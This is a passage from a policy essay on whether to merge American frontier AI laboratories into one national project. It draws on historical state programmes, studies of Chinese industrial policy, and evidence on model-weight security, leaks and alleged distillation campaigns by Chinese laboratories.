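| Funder that can stop failures | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.0 |
| Funder that cannot | −2.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 |

In a well-understood field, being unable to stop failures makes little difference, since a funder with that limit earns 1.4 by screening proposals, compared with 1.75 for a funder that can stop them. In a poorly understood field, the first funder does best by funding nothing, while the second can still earn 1.5 by trying every idea and dropping the bad ones. The table leaves out the cost of screening. If a panel cost more than 0.25 per proposal, the second funder would do better without one, and its advantage in the well-understood field would grow.

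Qian and Xu also found that the loss grows as the research stage becomes cheaper, and that a central bureaucracy may run fewer parallel projects, especially when uncertainty is high. They used the model to explain why centralised economies did badly in computing but not in nuclear technology or aerospace. Engineers understood the physics of rockets from the start, whereas computer science was still new when the Soviet Union built its first computers.

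AI research resembles both fields. Developers can forecast fairly well how much a larger training run will reduce an AI system's errors in predicting text, so a planning committee could judge a proposal for a bigger run of a familiar kind. The model implies the greatest loss from centralising small experiments with new methods, which are cheap and hard to judge in advance.

The contrast between governments and markets is weaker than the model suggests. Meta lost more than $70 billion on virtual reality between 2020 and 2025, because its founder controls the company and could keep funding the work. A laboratory inside Google also has a single funder. And governments do sometimes cancel projects, as Congress did in 1993 with the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion. Still, if Meta persists with a bad idea, OpenAI and Anthropic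 can ignore it, whereas a bad idea in a single national project would take up the whole country's frontier research.

### Seven programmes

The table lists the cases each side of this argument usually cites. The costs measure different things, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Programme | Goal | Duration | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Land a person on the Moon and return before 1970 | 1961–1972 | About $26 billion at the time | First landing in July 1969 |
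| China's bombs and satellite | Atomic and hydrogen bombs, missiles, a satellite | 1955–1970 | 10.7 billion yuan for the atomic bomb alone | Atomic bomb in 1964, hydrogen bomb in 1967, satellite in 1970 |
| Japan's Fifth Generation | Parallel computers that reason by logic | 1982–1992 | Over $400 million | Working machines that few people wanted |
| Soviet Unified System | A range of computers compatible with IBM's | From 1967 to about 1990 | No reliable total | Thousands of useful machines, years behind IBM |
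| China's "Big Fund" | A self-sufficient chip industry | Since 2014 | About 687 billion yuan raised | Strong firms in memory and tools, but missed targets |
| Chinese electric vehicles | A competitive new car industry | Since 2009 | About $231 billion in support by 2023 | Over 70 per cent of world output in 2024 |
| Chinese solar panels | An export industry, later clean power | Since the early 2000s | Over $50 billion invested in factories, 2011–2022 | Over 80 per cent of world output |

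### The Moon and the bomb

President Kennedy set a goal for Apollo so clear that almost nobody could dispute whether NASA had met it. NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, according to a draft of *Moonshot*, a study of the programme's economic effects (Kantor and Whalley, 2023). In 1965 the agency employed about 34,000 people directly and its contractors employed another 377,000, so Apollo combined one buyer with very many private suppliers. NASA also had no commercial customers to lose.

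The Apollo programme nearly made a serious mistake early on in choosing how to land on the Moon. NASA's planners favoured landing one large craft, either launched whole or assembled in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, an engineer at a NASA research centre, argued for leaving the main craft in orbit around the Moon and sending down a small lander. His colleagues dismissed the idea. NASA adopted it in 1962, but only because Houbolt had bypassed the hierarchy and written directly to one of the agency's most senior officials the year before.

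The Soviet lunar programme, which lost to the more unified Apollo programme, is the best historical argument for merging AI projects. Although the Soviet economy was centrally planned, the country divided its lunar work among design bureaus whose leaders fought over money and methods. Sergei Korolev, who led the landing project, fell out with the country's leading rocket-engine designer, Valentin Glushko, over which fuel to use. Korolev had to get his engines from an aircraft-engine bureau, and used 30 of them in the first stage of his rocket. All four test launches failed between 1969 and 1972. Fragmentation was not the only cause of the defeat, because the Soviet Union also started later and spent less than the United States.

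China's nuclear and satellite programme is the usual model for the whole-nation system. After Soviet experts left in 1960, planners gave priority to enriching uranium and put plutonium aside. From 1962 a commission under the premier, Zhou Enlai, could order ministries, provinces and the army to supply what the work needed. The historians John Lewis and Xue Litai estimated that the atomic bomb cost more than China's defence budget for 1957 and 1958. The state kept funding the programme through a famine that killed tens of millions.

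China's nuclear weapons programme tested a hydrogen bomb less than three years after its first atomic bomb, while the United States took more than seven years. Chinese scientists had to work out the design themselves, but unlike the first American designers, they knew from the start that such a weapon was possible.

The Chinese state has done worse with products that must compete for customers. In 2008 it founded COMAC to build an airliner to rival Boeing's and Airbus's. The aircraft entered service 15 years later and still used Western engines. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which only has to work, an airliner must also satisfy airlines on fuel, maintenance and resale value.

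### Two computer programmes

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry had a good record when it launched the Fifth Generation project. From 1976 to 1980 it had brought competing electronics companies together to develop better ways of making chips. The government paid about two-fifths of the cost, and the companies soon led the world in memory chips. They had been trying to catch up with IBM and American chipmakers, so they knew roughly what they had to achieve.

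Japan's Fifth Generation project had no existing example to follow. Its planners bet that computers of the 1990s would reason by applying logical rules to stored knowledge, using special hardware with many processors. They set a target of 100 million to a billion logical steps a second, and the largest machine roughly reached the lower figure. But the target measured speed, not whether the machines would be useful. Programs for useful reasoning proved much harder to write than the planners had expected, and ordinary commercial computers had become fast enough to make the special hardware unattractive.

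Japan's Fifth Generation computer project is weaker evidence against state programmes than its reputation suggests. The government ended the main project after ten years, as planned. It cost little, and Japan's computer makers kept their other research. The American response, the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative, cost about $1 billion and also missed its goals for machine intelligence. Private American companies that sold specialised AI computers failed in the same period. However, other American organisations were working on different approaches. A true merger of Japan's computer industry would have put far more at risk than the Fifth Generation project did.

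Soviet computer planners chose a goal that IBM had already reached. By the mid-1960s Soviet institutes were building many kinds of computer, some of them good, but these could not run one another's programs. At the end of 1967 the government decided to replace most of them with a common range, and it settled on copying IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. Sergei Lebedev, the country's most distinguished computer designer, opposed the decision.

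Copying gave Soviet users a common standard and access to a large stock of Western software. But the first machines in the range reached users only in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the successor to the machines being copied. Soviet engineers then had to copy the successor too, and they never caught up. In Qian and Xu's terms, the planners had turned an uncertain problem into one that a committee could judge, but they had abandoned several of their own lines to do so. Western export controls and poor Soviet components also held the industry back, so the failure only partly supports Qian and Xu's theory.

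### Chips, cars and solar panels

China's Big Fund, formally the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, invests state money in chip companies. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Its professional managers were supposed to choose companies more carefully than officials handing out grants would.

In 2022 anti-corruption investigators opened cases against Ding Wenwu, the head of China's state chip investment fund, and several people who had managed its money. They also investigated Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group that had received money from the fund. Unigroup had defaulted on its debts in 2020 after years of buying companies with borrowed money. In 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for corruption.

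Yet Unigroup also founded YMTC, one of the programme's best results. In 2022 YMTC was among the first companies in the world to sell flash memory with more than 200 layers. Chinese makers of etching and cleaning machines have also grown quickly. The fund was much less successful in its broader aim. A 2015 plan called for China to supply 70 per cent of its own chips by 2025, and the research firm IC Insights put the share at 16.7 per cent in 2021. The same weakness in advanced manufacturing keeps Huawei's output of AI chips small.

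The third round of funding was larger than the first two combined. Its size could reflect either a soft budget constraint, where the state keeps covering losses, or a reasonable response to American export controls, which had given Chinese chipmakers a captive market and made the effort more urgent.

China's electric vehicle programme went much better, although it also wasted a lot of money. In 2016 the finance ministry exposed companies that had claimed subsidies for vehicles they had not sold or even built. By 2019 China had around 500 registered electric vehicle makers, most of which have since disappeared. But much of the support lowered the price buyers paid for cars, so a maker needed customers to keep receiving it. Officials also let Tesla build a factory in Shanghai, which gave Chinese firms a strong competitor.

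Foreign customers did much to determine which Chinese solar companies survived. German and other European subsidies created the early demand for panels, and Chinese companies competed to meet it. Local officials still tried to save favoured companies. In 2012 the city of Xinyu used public money to help repay LDK Solar's debts, but the company later went bankrupt. The surviving companies make panels extremely cheaply, though many of the largest lost money in 2024 because the industry had built far more factories than it needed.

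Maskin and Xu describe two theories of why competition between Chinese localities might harden budgets, making governments less likely to rescue failing firms. One is that a city has less money for rescues than the central government. The other is that cities compete for investors by building roads and power lines, and a rescue leaves less money for these. Competition also leads localities to duplicate each other's efforts. In NewsDay's *The hidden costs of China's industrial policy*, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) list rival local subsidies for the same industries among the policy's costs, though they accept that the policy helped particular industries and technologies to develop. China's greatest recent industrial successes therefore came from a messy system of many public funders and fierce private competition that was quite unlike a single national project.

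The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes industrial policy, argues that Chinese failures greatly outnumber successes in aircraft and semiconductors, and that even electric vehicles are a doubtful success because of overcapacity. This is a fair criticism of value for money, but a government competing with a rival country may accept many failures in return for one world-leading success.

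### What the studies measured

Historical cases are easy to cherry-pick, so broader studies are a useful check. Most of them measure productivity or growth, which matter to the race with China mainly if the race lasts long enough for a stronger economy to help.

American research in the Second World War gives the most favourable result. The Office of Scientific Research and Development spent about half a billion dollars through more than 2,000 contracts with companies and universities, on problems from radar to penicillin. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) collected data on all the inventions it funded and tracked patenting by county and technology, comparing the areas where the office had been most active with the rest. Wartime funding was followed by clusters of invention, with more high-tech companies and jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. The office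 set the problems centrally but spread the work widely, and the government closed it after the war.

Apollo did much less for the wider economy. To separate NASA's effect from growth that would have happened anyway, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports to identify Soviet space technologies, and American patents from before 1958 to find the industries and counties that already specialised in similar technology. These were likely to win NASA contracts for reasons unrelated to later local growth. They then compared these industries and counties with others from 1947 to 1992.

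Kantor and Whalley said on the American Economic Association podcast episode *Technological spillovers* (2025) that employment and capital grew by 35 to 50 per cent at companies in the favoured industries and counties. But they found no sign that the gains spread to other industries nearby or to neighbouring counties. Florida State University (2026) reports their estimate that each dollar spent on the space programme raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. Their 2023 draft put the figure at $1.60, so the estimate is sensitive to the method. The published paper, *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), concludes that the programme had "only modest economic effects" even in space-related sectors.

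The study covers manufacturing but not NASA's own research centres or the universities, so it may miss some benefits. Kantor's explanation is that Apollo sped up and combined existing ideas more than it produced new ones. Apollo still achieved its purpose of reaching the Moon, which suggests that a project could win a race to a fixed target without making the country much better at research.

Most of the evidence on Chinese subsidies counts against state-led programmes. Branstetter, Li and Ren, in *Picking Winners?*, studied companies listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2007 to 2018. Direct subsidies to these companies rose from $4 billion to $29 billion a year, according to Stanford SCCEI's summary of the study, *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?* Larger companies were much more likely to receive subsidies, and more productive companies were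 less likely to. Productivity then grew more slowly in the subsidised companies, and even subsidies labelled as support for research and innovation did not raise it.

The comparison cannot prove that subsidies caused the slowdown, because officials may have subsidised companies that were already in trouble. Employment rose in the year of the subsidy and fell back afterwards, which could mean that officials wanted to protect jobs or that companies hired briefly to qualify. Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal* also notes that China uses the same tools to support growth, employment and social stability as it does to support strategic industries. *Industrial policy* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2019) found that the state's "white list" of shipyards to support missed the most efficient ones.

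Other studies found better results. *Governance and Effects of Public R&D Subsidies*, by Guo, Guo and Jiang, examines Chinese research subsidies from 1998 to 2007. The subsidies went to more productive companies, which then improved further, and the improvement was greater after the government decentralised the choice of recipients. VoxChina's *Industrial Policy and Retaliatory Protection under the WTO* reports that subsidies raised companies' revenue growth, but retaliatory foreign tariffs cancelled about a quarter of the gain. How a government chooses recipients seems to matter at least as much as whether it subsidises them.

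The best estimate of the cost to the whole economy comes from an IMF paper, *Industrial Policy in China*. Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) used company accounts and land records to add up cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured sectors, which came to about 4 per cent of GDP a year. They then used a model of the economy to estimate how far industrial policy had pushed labour and capital into the wrong places. Subsidies tended to cause too much production, while trade barriers and regulation caused too little. Together they reduced productivity by about 1.2 per cent, so China produced that much less from the same workers and capital.

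That is a real loss, but small enough that a government might accept it to lead in AI. The estimate leaves out the value of military strength and of relying less on foreign suppliers, and it averages industries where policy worked with others where it failed. According to slides from a January 2026 IMF seminar (IMF, 2026), one additional industrial policy is linked to a 5.6 per cent rise, after four years, in a measure of how heavily a country specialises in exporting the targeted product. The rise was 9 per cent for products that were already competitive. This gives some support for helping an industry that is already strong, as American AI is, but no particular support for merging its companies.

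### Chinese venture capital in AI

The study most closely related to AI concerns funds through which Chinese governments buy shares in young companies. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) identified 1,863 of these funds, with a total of $912 billion across all industries by mid-2023. Almost three-quarters of the money went through intermediate funds, some of which invested in yet more funds, so the economists followed the chain of ownership through four layers until they could link over 90 per cent of the investments to particular companies.

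About 23 per cent of the money, or roughly $210 billion, went to AI, compared with 21 per cent of private venture capital. But the economists identified AI companies from the business descriptions in official registers, which list 1.4 million of them, and most of these cannot have had anything to do with frontier models.

Chinese government funds backed companies that had produced less software than those private funds chose. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* found that these companies' output grew faster after the investment, rising 500 per cent by 2023, but that they still produced less software in total than privately backed companies. Fast percentage growth is easier from a low base, and the study is descriptive, so it does not prove that the investment caused the growth.

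When government and private funds invested in the same company, the government invested first in 71 per cent of cases. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when it had invested through another fund. Beraja and colleagues think private investors treat the government's choice as information about which companies fit official policy. This information is useful in China, where an official can ruin a business, and would be less useful to investors in California.

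Most of China's government venture capital funds belong to provinces and cities, and poorer regions have many of them. This spreads money to places that private investors neglect, whereas a planner trying to reach the frontier first would probably concentrate it. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* links the move from subsidies to government venture capital with fewer but better new companies. So the Chinese state seems to have become better at investing by acting more like a private investor, with many separate funds.

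### Which features frontier AI has

The cases suggest four features that help a state programme. The table relies on judgement, and seven well-known cases are too few for statistical analysis.

| | Clear target | One main buyer | Known science | Competing suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Mostly | For contracts |
| China's bombs and satellite | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Fifth Generation | Precise but wrong | No | No | Little |
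| Soviet Unified System | Yes, but it kept moving | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Big Fund | Partly | No | Yes, abroad | Some |
| Electric vehicles and solar | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes |
| American frontier AI today | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| A merged American project | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |

All the clear successes used known science. Having a single buyer helped Apollo and the Chinese bomb programme, whose products nobody else wanted, but electric cars succeeded with millions of buyers. China built its bomb without competing suppliers, so a programme can succeed without competition if its planners know what to build.

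A project to reach AGI would lack a comparable target. The U.S.-China Commission's definition of AGI mixes two thresholds. If a project's managers can choose the test, they may repeat Japan's mistake of meeting a numerical target that turns out not to matter. A narrower task would suit the state better. For example, officials could specify a model that finds and repairs security flaws in a given set of military software, then check whether it works.

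China's position is different because it is behind. Its laboratories can see what American models do, so they know each new ability is possible before they try to reproduce it. A committee in Beijing can therefore judge proposals more easily than one in Washington could, and the fear that China would gain more from centralising has some basis. But the Soviet computer industry also had a visible target, and trying to match it kept Soviet machines years behind. A state that directs its laboratories to reproduce the best foreign model can catch up only while it moves faster than the leader. Once it has caught up, it faces the same uncertainty as the leader and the same risk of backing the wrong idea.

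### Apollo as a model for AI

Some supporters of a national effort think the Manhattan Project is the wrong precedent. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer the Apollo programme, which was public and run by civilians. Matt Chessen is a former American diplomat who works at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They argue that a secret military project would make Americans distrust AI, as they came to distrust nuclear power, and would concentrate power among a few people. They also accept Ding's view that national strength depends on spreading a technology widely.

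They argue that a project modelled on the atomic bomb programme would lead to a contest in large-scale construction, at which China excels. They cite China's plans for 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and its much faster expansion of electricity supply. They think China can partly make up for its weaker chips by using more of them, and more efficiently. The argument is persuasive about power stations, but China's shortage of advanced chips still limits what it can do with the electricity.

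Their proposed programme would pay for energy, data, safety research, education and help for small businesses, along with technical approaches that companies neglect. Much of this is sensible, and none of it needs a merger. But it hardly resembles the Apollo programme, which succeeded with one goal and a deadline. Their programme would have at least seven aims, several with no obvious end. Apollo's record is also weakest on the spread of technology, which they care about most. Kantor and Whalley found little sign that Apollo's technology spread, even though the programme was open and civilian.

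Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines, is a closer match for a field with several capable companies. In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye recommends a similar programme and describes a workshop where six professional forecasters and five policy experts discussed the government's role. They doubted that the government could manage AI development directly on Cold War lines, because private companies have the expertise, but saw a stronger case for government help with security. Laye is certain that a programme like Warp Speed could produce, within a year, an AI system that speeds up research tenfold, but he gives no evidence for that.

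The US government announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 and committed about $18 billion by the end of the year. It backed several vaccines based on different technologies and paid to manufacture doses before anyone knew which would work. Regulators authorised the first two that December. One came from Pfizer, which had accepted a large advance order but no federal money to develop its vaccine. Sanofi and GSK's vaccine gave disappointing results in older people and fell a year or more behind, but the country had other vaccines and did not have to wait for it.

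Maskin and Xu describe a theory that helps explain why this arrangement can be disciplined. A funder is less likely to rescue a poor project when it has a better use for the money. The government always had a better use for its money because several vaccines were in trials. A government that bought research or computing from five AI laboratories could likewise move its money when one of them fell behind. If it had merged them, it would have to find an alternative inside the project, where the director whose plan was failing might also control the budget for replacing that plan.

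## Whether one project keeps its secrets better

Better security is probably the best argument for a merger, because companies that race one another have a reason to skimp on it, and much of the loss from a theft falls on the country. An eight-month lead is of little use if the other side can copy the finished model in a week. A single project would probably be harder to steal from, but the government could get much of the same benefit by imposing strict security on several firms. A merger would not by itself stop rivals from copying a model that is on sale. Under strict secrecy, American laboratories would also lose some of their best researchers, many of whom come from China.

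### Three ways to lose a lead

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole result of its training, but the lead grows again as the owner trains better models. Suppose a rival that would otherwise be eight months behind steals the newest model every six months and takes a month to put each copy to use. Its lag then ranges from one month to seven and averages four, half what it would have been. The thief can also spend the money it saved on improving the stolen model, as Jeremie and Edouard Harris point out in *America's Superintelligence Project*. But stealing weights doesn't provide chips, and China's shortage would limit how many copies it could run. That limit matters more if laboratories come to use large numbers of AI agents for research.

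Ideas leak through publications, conversations and staff who change jobs. A rival that learns a training method still has to get chips and train a model, but it can use the method in every later model. Researchers told the Harrises that some methods make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain them to another in ten minutes. Epoch AI's best guess is that all new methods together achieve a tenfold gain in a year, so such ideas must be rare.

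A rival that pays for access to a model can distil it by training its own model on the answers, without breaking in. Better security at the data centre doesn't prevent this, because the developer sells those answers to customers. However, the rival learns only how the model behaves on the tasks it asks about, not how the developer built it, and it can't start until the model is on sale.

### What Gladstone AI found

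The Harris brothers run Gladstone AI, a company that advises the American government on AI security. Over 12 months they interviewed more than 100 people, including laboratory researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, former special forces soldiers, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone reach and remove the company's most valuable weights. He said the company left both unrepaired for months. The Harrises recommend assuming that the Chinese government knows all of the American laboratories' algorithmic secrets.

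Outsiders cannot check these claims because most of the witnesses are anonymous and Gladstone redacted many details. Many of the interviewees also find weaknesses for a living. If China really had every secret and regularly took the weights too, its laboratories should be less than seven months behind, unless a shortage of chips explains the rest of the gap. The seven-month gap already reflects whatever China has managed to steal or copy, so better security could lengthen the lead, but the public evidence is not enough to estimate by how much.

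Sabotage is a separate danger. In November 2024 the Harrises toured a data centre with former special forces operators, who thought an attack costing $30,000 or less could disable the $2 billion site. The site's head of security expected repairs to take at least six months. A merged project that relied on one huge site could lose most of its lead in such an attack, although it could reduce the risk by spreading its work over several sites.

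The study supports a merger less strongly than its title suggests. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists the Harrises asked, including some inside the government, doubted that the government would run such a project well day to day. The Harrises would limit the government's role to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the AI and the chain of command. They also want excellent security at existing laboratories even if Washington never starts a national project.

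### How secure the laboratories are

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, provides the usual measure of a laboratory's security. It sets out five levels, each defined by the kind of attacker the laboratory could probably keep out.

| Level | Attacker | Rough budget of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
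| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in their standard operations | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies, in their top-priority operations | $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. SL5 involves keeping the weights on a completely isolated network, which is hard to combine with selling a model to millions of people, so it would suit unreleased models better.

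Laboratories publish few details of their defences, so outsiders cannot be sure which level each has reached in 2026. Anthropic's security standard from May 2025 is closest to SL3. The company designed it to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated state attackers. An expert who often works with the laboratories told the Harrises that the next generation of models might already need SL4, and that reaching it would take 18 months to two years. By that estimate, a laboratory that began when the study came out in April 2025 would reach SL4 between October 2026 and April 2027. Several specialists thought SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres.

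A merger does not shorten this work and might lengthen it, because the project would inherit five sets of software and buildings and have to secure them while reorganising. The project would also still depend on Taiwanese chips and Chinese electrical parts, which the Harrises regard as openings for spies and saboteurs.

### Documented cases

The best-documented case is a theft of ideas and designs. In 2024 the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with taking AI trade secrets and passing them to two companies in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Prosecutors said that over about a year he copied hundreds of confidential files into a personal account, many of them about Google's chips and the software that runs them in large clusters. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Google has far more security experience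 than most AI companies, which suggests that insiders are a risk at any laboratory.

In 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and executives believed he was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

Model weights have leaked too. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. Both leaks began with people who had permission to use the weights, so limiting that permission would have helped more than merging companies. No theft of a leading American model by China has been publicly confirmed, but a successful theft by a spy agency would probably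 stay secret, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that none has happened.

### The distillation accusations of 2026

Distillation is the channel with the most published numbers, nearly all of them from the companies that say they are its victims. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to question its Claude models:

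| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and the Chinese laboratories allegedly got access through resellers. Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. It caught MiniMax's copying campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, so a model may be mostly safe from copying only until the day it goes on sale.

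These numbers are large enough to matter for some purposes. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples produced with its own R1, and they became much better at mathematics. MiniMax allegedly collected 16 times as many from Claude. DeepSeek allegedly collected less than a fifth of 800,000, so it is hard to explain its strength by copying from Claude alone.

American officials say that DeepSeek used other models as well. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused the six of taking billions of tokens over millions of interactions since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that DeepSeek allegedly targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok,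 and that Z.ai had allegedly extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. The agencies thought that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered them.

Distillation is cheap. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.5. At that price, 100 billion tokens cost $2.5 million, a small sum for companies that have raised billions of dollars.

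CyberScoop reports that the agencies went further and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The counts don't show that, because they don't measure how much worse the Chinese models would be without distillation. DeepSeek also invented useful methods and trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, far more than anyone accuses it of taking from American models.

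China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said Washington was using them as a pretext for an industrial monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. In Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a ministry spokesperson describes distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Developers do commonly distil their own models, but the accusation is about using false accounts to copy someone else's. Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory, and none of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions.

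The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard the effect is to prove. After K3 launched in July, American officials accused Moonshot of distillation, and Moonshot denied that K3 was made that way. Several researchers said the charge lacked evidence, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm the charge, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

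On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models, Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. OpenAI had recorded 16,000 attempts by more than 4,000 users to extract its models' hidden reasoning, in bursts on 24 and 25 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. It did not say how many of the users had links to Moonshot, or how many attempts worked. Moonshot had already released K3 by then, so those attempts cannot explain how good the model was at launch. Anthropic's September figures are larger. It said that in one ten-day period Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's own customers to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

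Merging the American laboratories would make distillation harder, because a single seller could shut a company out of all their models. Today, a company that loses access to Claude can turn to GPT or Gemini. But separate laboratories can also warn one another. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other laboratories and cloud companies, and OpenAI has passed its findings to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to Axios, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that abilities obtained by distillation may not last as detection improves.

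The surest protection is to stop selling the best models. Any laboratory could do that without merging, but the first to stop would lose sales to its competitors. A single project would not have that problem, though it would still give up the revenue that now pays for chips.

### How fast open models catch up

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is a rough measure of how long an American ability stays exclusive, however others acquire it. Many of the leading open models are Chinese. In 2024 Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by five to 22 months, depending on the test. Its estimate in October 2025 was about three months on average, and its estimate for 2026 is about four. Epoch changed its method after 2024, so the drop in the lag is less certain than the recent figures.

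The four-month lag is measured from a model's release. If a laboratory uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model that matches it four months after release is seven months behind. A single project that released nothing could lengthen the lag further, because rivals could neither distil its models nor see which abilities were possible.

The same figures are a reason not to expect too much from secrecy. Open models catch up through independent research, published methods, distillation and perhaps theft, and better security affects only some of these. According to Ruberry, Anthropic warned in September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so nobody can withdraw it once its weights are public.

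### One target or five

In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson ask whether a merged project would have a smaller attack surface, or fewer places where an intruder could get in. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, perhaps fewer models to guard, more money than any single company, and closer help from the government. But it would also be a more tempting target, and might face serious attacks sooner, before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it could even have more weak points than the separate companies, because some risks rise with the number of staff and buildings.

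They conclude that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that attackers would have a stronger motive to steal them, and they do not know which effect would be larger. They expect a merger to do more against other thieves than against China, which is among the most capable attackers and would have an especially strong motive. This is a good reason to merge for someone who worries mainly about terrorists or small states getting a dangerous model, but merging helps much less in a race with China.

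Some invented numbers make the trade-off clearer. Suppose that each of five laboratories has a 10 per cent chance of losing its best model in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent

If the five models are about equally good, China needs to steal only one. A single project with a 10 per cent risk would then be much safer, unless the extra attention multiplied its risk about fourfold. If only one laboratory has a model worth stealing, the risk with separate companies is 10 per cent, and even a small increase in attacks would make the merger worse. RAND's figures for attackers' budgets suggest that the increase might not be small, because the budget could rise a hundredfold if a merger led Beijing to move from a standard operation to a top-priority one.

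A theft from a merged project would also reveal more, because one spy might learn the methods of all five former companies rather than only those of, say, Anthropic. Managers could divide the project into compartments, but then its researchers would lose some of the benefit of sharing ideas.

The Manhattan Project was a single project with military guards, censored mail and a remote site, but it still lost its plutonium bomb design to the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required, but Robert Oppenheimer persuaded him to allow freer discussion inside Los Alamos. The laboratory finished the bomb quickly, and at least four people there spied for the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy of the American plutonium design. The historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved Soviet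 scientists one to two years.

### Imposing security on several firms

The government could instead set one demanding standard for all frontier laboratories and help them meet it. Companies would resist less if their rivals faced the same costs. In the earlier example, cutting each laboratory's yearly risk from 10 to 2 per cent would reduce the chance of at least one loss from 41 to just under 10 per cent, about the same as for the single project. That is a large improvement to ask of five companies, but it would avoid the disruption of a merger. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government could not secure several projects, though they say they are not security experts.

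Gladstone's recommendations fit this approach well. The Harrises want the government to send laboratories regular threat intelligence and the NSA to work directly with each laboratory. Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act could also help.

American defence contractors such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin already work this way, keeping classified programmes in separate companies under common rules. Hackers working with China still stole data on the F-35 fighter and other aircraft. Government ownership doesn't guarantee better security either. In 2015 officials found that hackers they linked to China had taken background-check files on more than 20 million people from the government's personnel office. The files included applications for security clearances.

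A common security standard would be expensive, because five companies would each have to build secure sites and hire from the same small group of specialists. A merger would reduce this duplication, but the government could also reduce it by applying the highest standard only to the few laboratories whose models are close to the frontier.

### The researchers

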